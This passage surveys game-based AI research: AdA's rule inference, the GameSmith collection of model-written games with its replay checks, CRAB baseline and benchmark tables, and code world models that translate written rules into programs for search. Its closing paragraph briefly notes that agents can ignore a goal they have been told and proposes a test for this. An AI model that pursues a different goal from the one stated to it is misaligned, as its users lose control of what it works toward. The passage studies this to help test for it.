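These tests leave out the situation on the map with the closed door. The rules stay the same throughout an episode, and AdA's memory is cleared before the rules change, so it never has to give up a belief that used to be correct. A researcher could let AdA learn that the sphere and the cube make a purple cube, then switch the two rules before the next trial of the same episode. AdA might be slow to notice, because in training a rule that worked once kept working for the rest of the episode.

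### GameSmith: generated games for language models

Language models can read the rules of a game, so researchers can change the rules without designing a new kind of input. *SPIRAL* (2025) presents a self-play training method intended to improve language models' general reasoning. The models play three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny form of poker) and a trading game called Simple Negotiation. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to games that a language model writes.

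Each new game starts from one of three templates based on SPIRAL's games. The template contains fixed code that assigns rewards and controls what each player can see. GPT-5 first writes the rules in English and then writes the missing functions, such as those that determine which moves are legal and who has won. In one generated game, Pivot Flips, a new stone flips the stones in line with it.

Automatic tests replay each game from fixed random seeds. They check, among other things, that the game ends, that rewards sum to zero and that no hidden information leaks. A different model, Qwen3-32B, then writes its own version from the same English rules without seeing the first version. If the two versions ever produce different results, the game is rejected.

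When Li and colleagues deliberately reversed the winner throughout a game, all the replay tests still passed. Only the comparison with the second, independent version revealed the error, which would have trained a model to lose.

GPT-5 proposed 80 games, and 26 entered the final collection. Together with SPIRAL's three, they form 29 families, which Li and colleagues expanded into 336 variants:

| Type of variant | Number | Example | What it alters |
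|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 173 | Different marks or coordinates | Notation only |
| Rule | 86 | No first move in the centre | Dynamics or winning condition |
| Size | 77 | A five-by-five board | Board, or another size such as the deck |

Training has two stages. In the first, called distillation, Qwen3-32B plays the games against itself, and a smaller model learns to reproduce its reasoning and moves. In the second, the smaller model plays against itself and learns from wins and losses.

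The second stage needs an estimate of how well the model would normally do, so that an easy win doesn't count as a great success. SPIRAL keeps a running average for each variant and each side, but that average is unreliable when a model plays hundreds of variants only a few times each. GameSmith's method, CRAB, uses

b = (K · ȳ + κ · m) / (K + κ)

Here ȳ is the average result of K other recent games of the same variant, played from the same side. The number m is predicted from the variant's rules and size, using results across the whole collection, and κ, set to 4, controls the weight of m. If the model won three of four other games and lost one, ȳ is 0.5. With m at 0.1, b is 0.3.

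For each move, CRAB also subtracts half of V, an estimate of the current position's value. If V is 0.4, a win counts as 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5 and a loss as −1.5. In the grid games, the template calculates V by looking two moves ahead and, if that doesn't settle the game, playing 16 random games to the end. V always follows the current rules, but it is available to the model only during training. Subtracting b and V reduces noise, and it doesn't change the goal of winning because neither depends on the move chosen.

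### Scores on reasoning tests

Li and colleagues' main results are averages over 13 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning:

| Model | Before training | SPIRAL games, distillation | SPIRAL games, then self-play | GameSmith, distillation | GameSmith, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 68.4 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
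| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 42.7 | 42.9 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

GameSmith does better than the SPIRAL games on every model, but most of the improvement comes from distillation, which accounts for 17.0 of the 19.4 points on Qwen3-4B-Base. Much of the gain from distillation has little to do with games, since distilling the same teacher's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems raised this model's score to 60.8. On Mistral-Nemo, the ordinary problems worked better than the games, with a score of 53.7 against 47.9.

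Variety did help when the amount of data was fixed. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 59.1 after distillation on 4 families and 63.5 after distillation on 23. Draws also became more common during self-play on SPIRAL's three games, reaching 25 to 31% of games by the end of training, compared with 5 to 15% on the GameSmith collection. CRAB beat SPIRAL's running average on all four models when both used GameSmith's games.

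In one control experiment, Li and colleagues deleted the teacher's reasoning and trained the models only on its final moves, which produced severe negative transfer. Qwen3-4B-Base's score fell to 28.8. The other three models' scores fell further, and 68 to 79% of their answers to the benchmark questions were formatted as game moves.

### The 54 held-out variants

To test play itself, Li and colleagues used 54 variants that neither the SPIRAL model nor the GameSmith model had trained on. They took one new encoding, one new rule and one new size from each of 18 families. For the rule, they held out the variant that most often changed the result when the same moves were replayed. The models played best-of-three series against Qwen3-4B-Instruct:

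| Training | Card games | Grid games | Negotiation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL games, distillation only | 34.1% | 12.8% | 32.7% | 26.7% |
| GameSmith, distillation only | 40.1% | 36.8% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| SPIRAL games, then self-play | 36.2% | 18.4% | 51.0% | 33.5% |
| GameSmith, then self-play | 40.7% | 40.6% | 48.7% | 42.5% |

The study reports these results by genre and does not separate new encodings, rules and sizes. Each type of change makes up a third of the series, so GameSmith's 42.5% could be the average of very different results, such as 60% on new encodings, 50% on new sizes and 17.5% on new rules.

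Li and colleagues also estimated how much the model's results in self-play varied between notations for the same game. This variance would be 0 for a player that treated all notations alike. It fell from 0.70 to 0.50 early in training and then stopped falling, so notation still affected the model's play.

GameSmith led the SPIRAL model by 13 points after distillation and by 9 points after self-play. Self-play improved both models but helped the SPIRAL model more. GameSmith's lead must therefore have come from the games in the distillation data, not from self-play or CRAB.

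That data gave GameSmith a large advantage on this test. The variants were new to both models, but GameSmith's model had seen the teacher play other versions of all 29 families, whereas the SPIRAL model had seen only three families. After self-play, it still lost a quarter of its grid games by choosing an occupied square or running out of space for its answer.

The result shows that a model trained on a set of games can handle variants of them better than a model that wasn't trained on most of those games. It is much weaker evidence that training on many games prepares a model for an unfamiliar one. A better test would hold out entire families of games. Li and colleagues already have models distilled on subsets of 4 to 23 families, so they could test each model on the families left out of its training.

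### Turning written rules into a program

A language model can also write the rules as a program and leave the choice of moves to a search algorithm. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro receives a game's rules in English and records of five games. It then writes Python functions that list the legal moves, carry out a move, recognise the end of the game and score the result. The system checks this code world model against every recorded step and sends any errors back to Gemini for correction. Monte Carlo tree search then chooses each move by running 1,000 simulations with the program.

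This means people don't have to write the rules in a formal language, as they did for general game-playing competitions. In five games without hidden information, two of them invented for the study, the system played about as well as the same search using the true rules. In nine of the study's ten games, it matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves.

Gin rummy was too complicated to translate reliably into code. Even after 500 calls to the language model, the program failed about a fifth of its tests, probably because scoring a hand takes several steps. It still beat Gemini, which played very badly.

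If a rule changes, the language model can write a new program from the new text. Search then recalculates the values of positions from the new moves and scoring, without relying on anything learned from the old game, so even an inverted goal causes no special difficulty.

How the system reads the rules still depends on what the language model learned in training, and so does an optional part of the evaluation. Lehrach and colleagues can ask the model to write formulas that score unfinished positions, then use a tournament to select the best one. Otherwise, the scores come from random games played to the end. A formula could carry over a habit from training, such as counting a queen as nine points in a variant where having a queen is a disadvantage. The tournament can reject that formula only if another candidate does better. In the experiments, a written formula helped in a bargaining game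 and made no clear difference in most of the other games.

### A program that passes its tests and loses

*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) points out that search needs no further training once it has a correct program of this kind. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, shows how an incorrect program can pass verification. He added a tiebreak based on material to a small board game, and the tiebreak decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players.

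A program that lacked this rule passed all its tests on random games. It also agreed with the true game on at least 98% of the positions that its planner visited. Yet it scored only 40.4% against a planner with the true rules, compared with 49.5% when both planners had them. Aguilar Martín estimates the expected harm from such a gap as

harm = cost × (1 − q)ᴺ

where q is the share of random games in which the rule matters and N is the number of games in the test. The cost here is 0.091. Five random games would miss the rule 88% of the time, for an expected harm of 0.080. With 100 games, the chance of missing it falls to 8% and the expected harm to 0.007. KataGo's losing pass probably had a similar cause.

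In Aguilar Martín's tests, the language models could translate rules they were told, but they never inferred a rule that the description left out, even when he also gave them examples in which it mattered. Lehrach and colleagues' system did not face this problem because it always had the full rules in English.

Better test games can expose such errors. In Beacon, a game with hidden information, a program with a faulty function for inferring what was hidden passed tests on 2,000 random games and then lost every match. Replacing one of those random games with one played by a trusted planner revealed the fault. This requires a planner that already plays the true game well, which may not be available when the rules have just changed.

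### Which ability each test measures

| Test | Knowing the rules | Playing well | Pursuing the right goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLand | Physics is fixed, so little to infer | Measured | Goal is stated; the score mixes it with skill |
| AdA | Must infer hidden rules | Measured in the same score | Goal is stated |
| GameSmith, reasoning benchmarks | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| GameSmith, held-out variants | Rules are stated | Measured | Goal is stated; the score mixes it with skill |
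| Code world models, accuracy tests | Measures translation of stated rules | Not measured | Measures whether the program scores results correctly |
| Code world models, matches | Errors matter only if they affect play | Measured | Search uses the program's scoring |

Of these tests, only AdA's requires a trained agent to infer rules during play, and none requires an agent to infer its goal. A designer who can state the goal in a form the agent understands avoids much of the ambiguity that caused trouble in the mazes. But the goals in XLand's tests are new combinations of familiar conditions, so the tests don't show what an agent would do with an unfamiliar condition.

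Agents can also ignore a goal they have been told. GameSmith's collection contains games that could test for this. In one, completing a straight line loses, and some rule variants swap the winner and the loser. As with Misère Hex, a researcher could check whether a model that has read the rules still completes lines sooner than a random player would.
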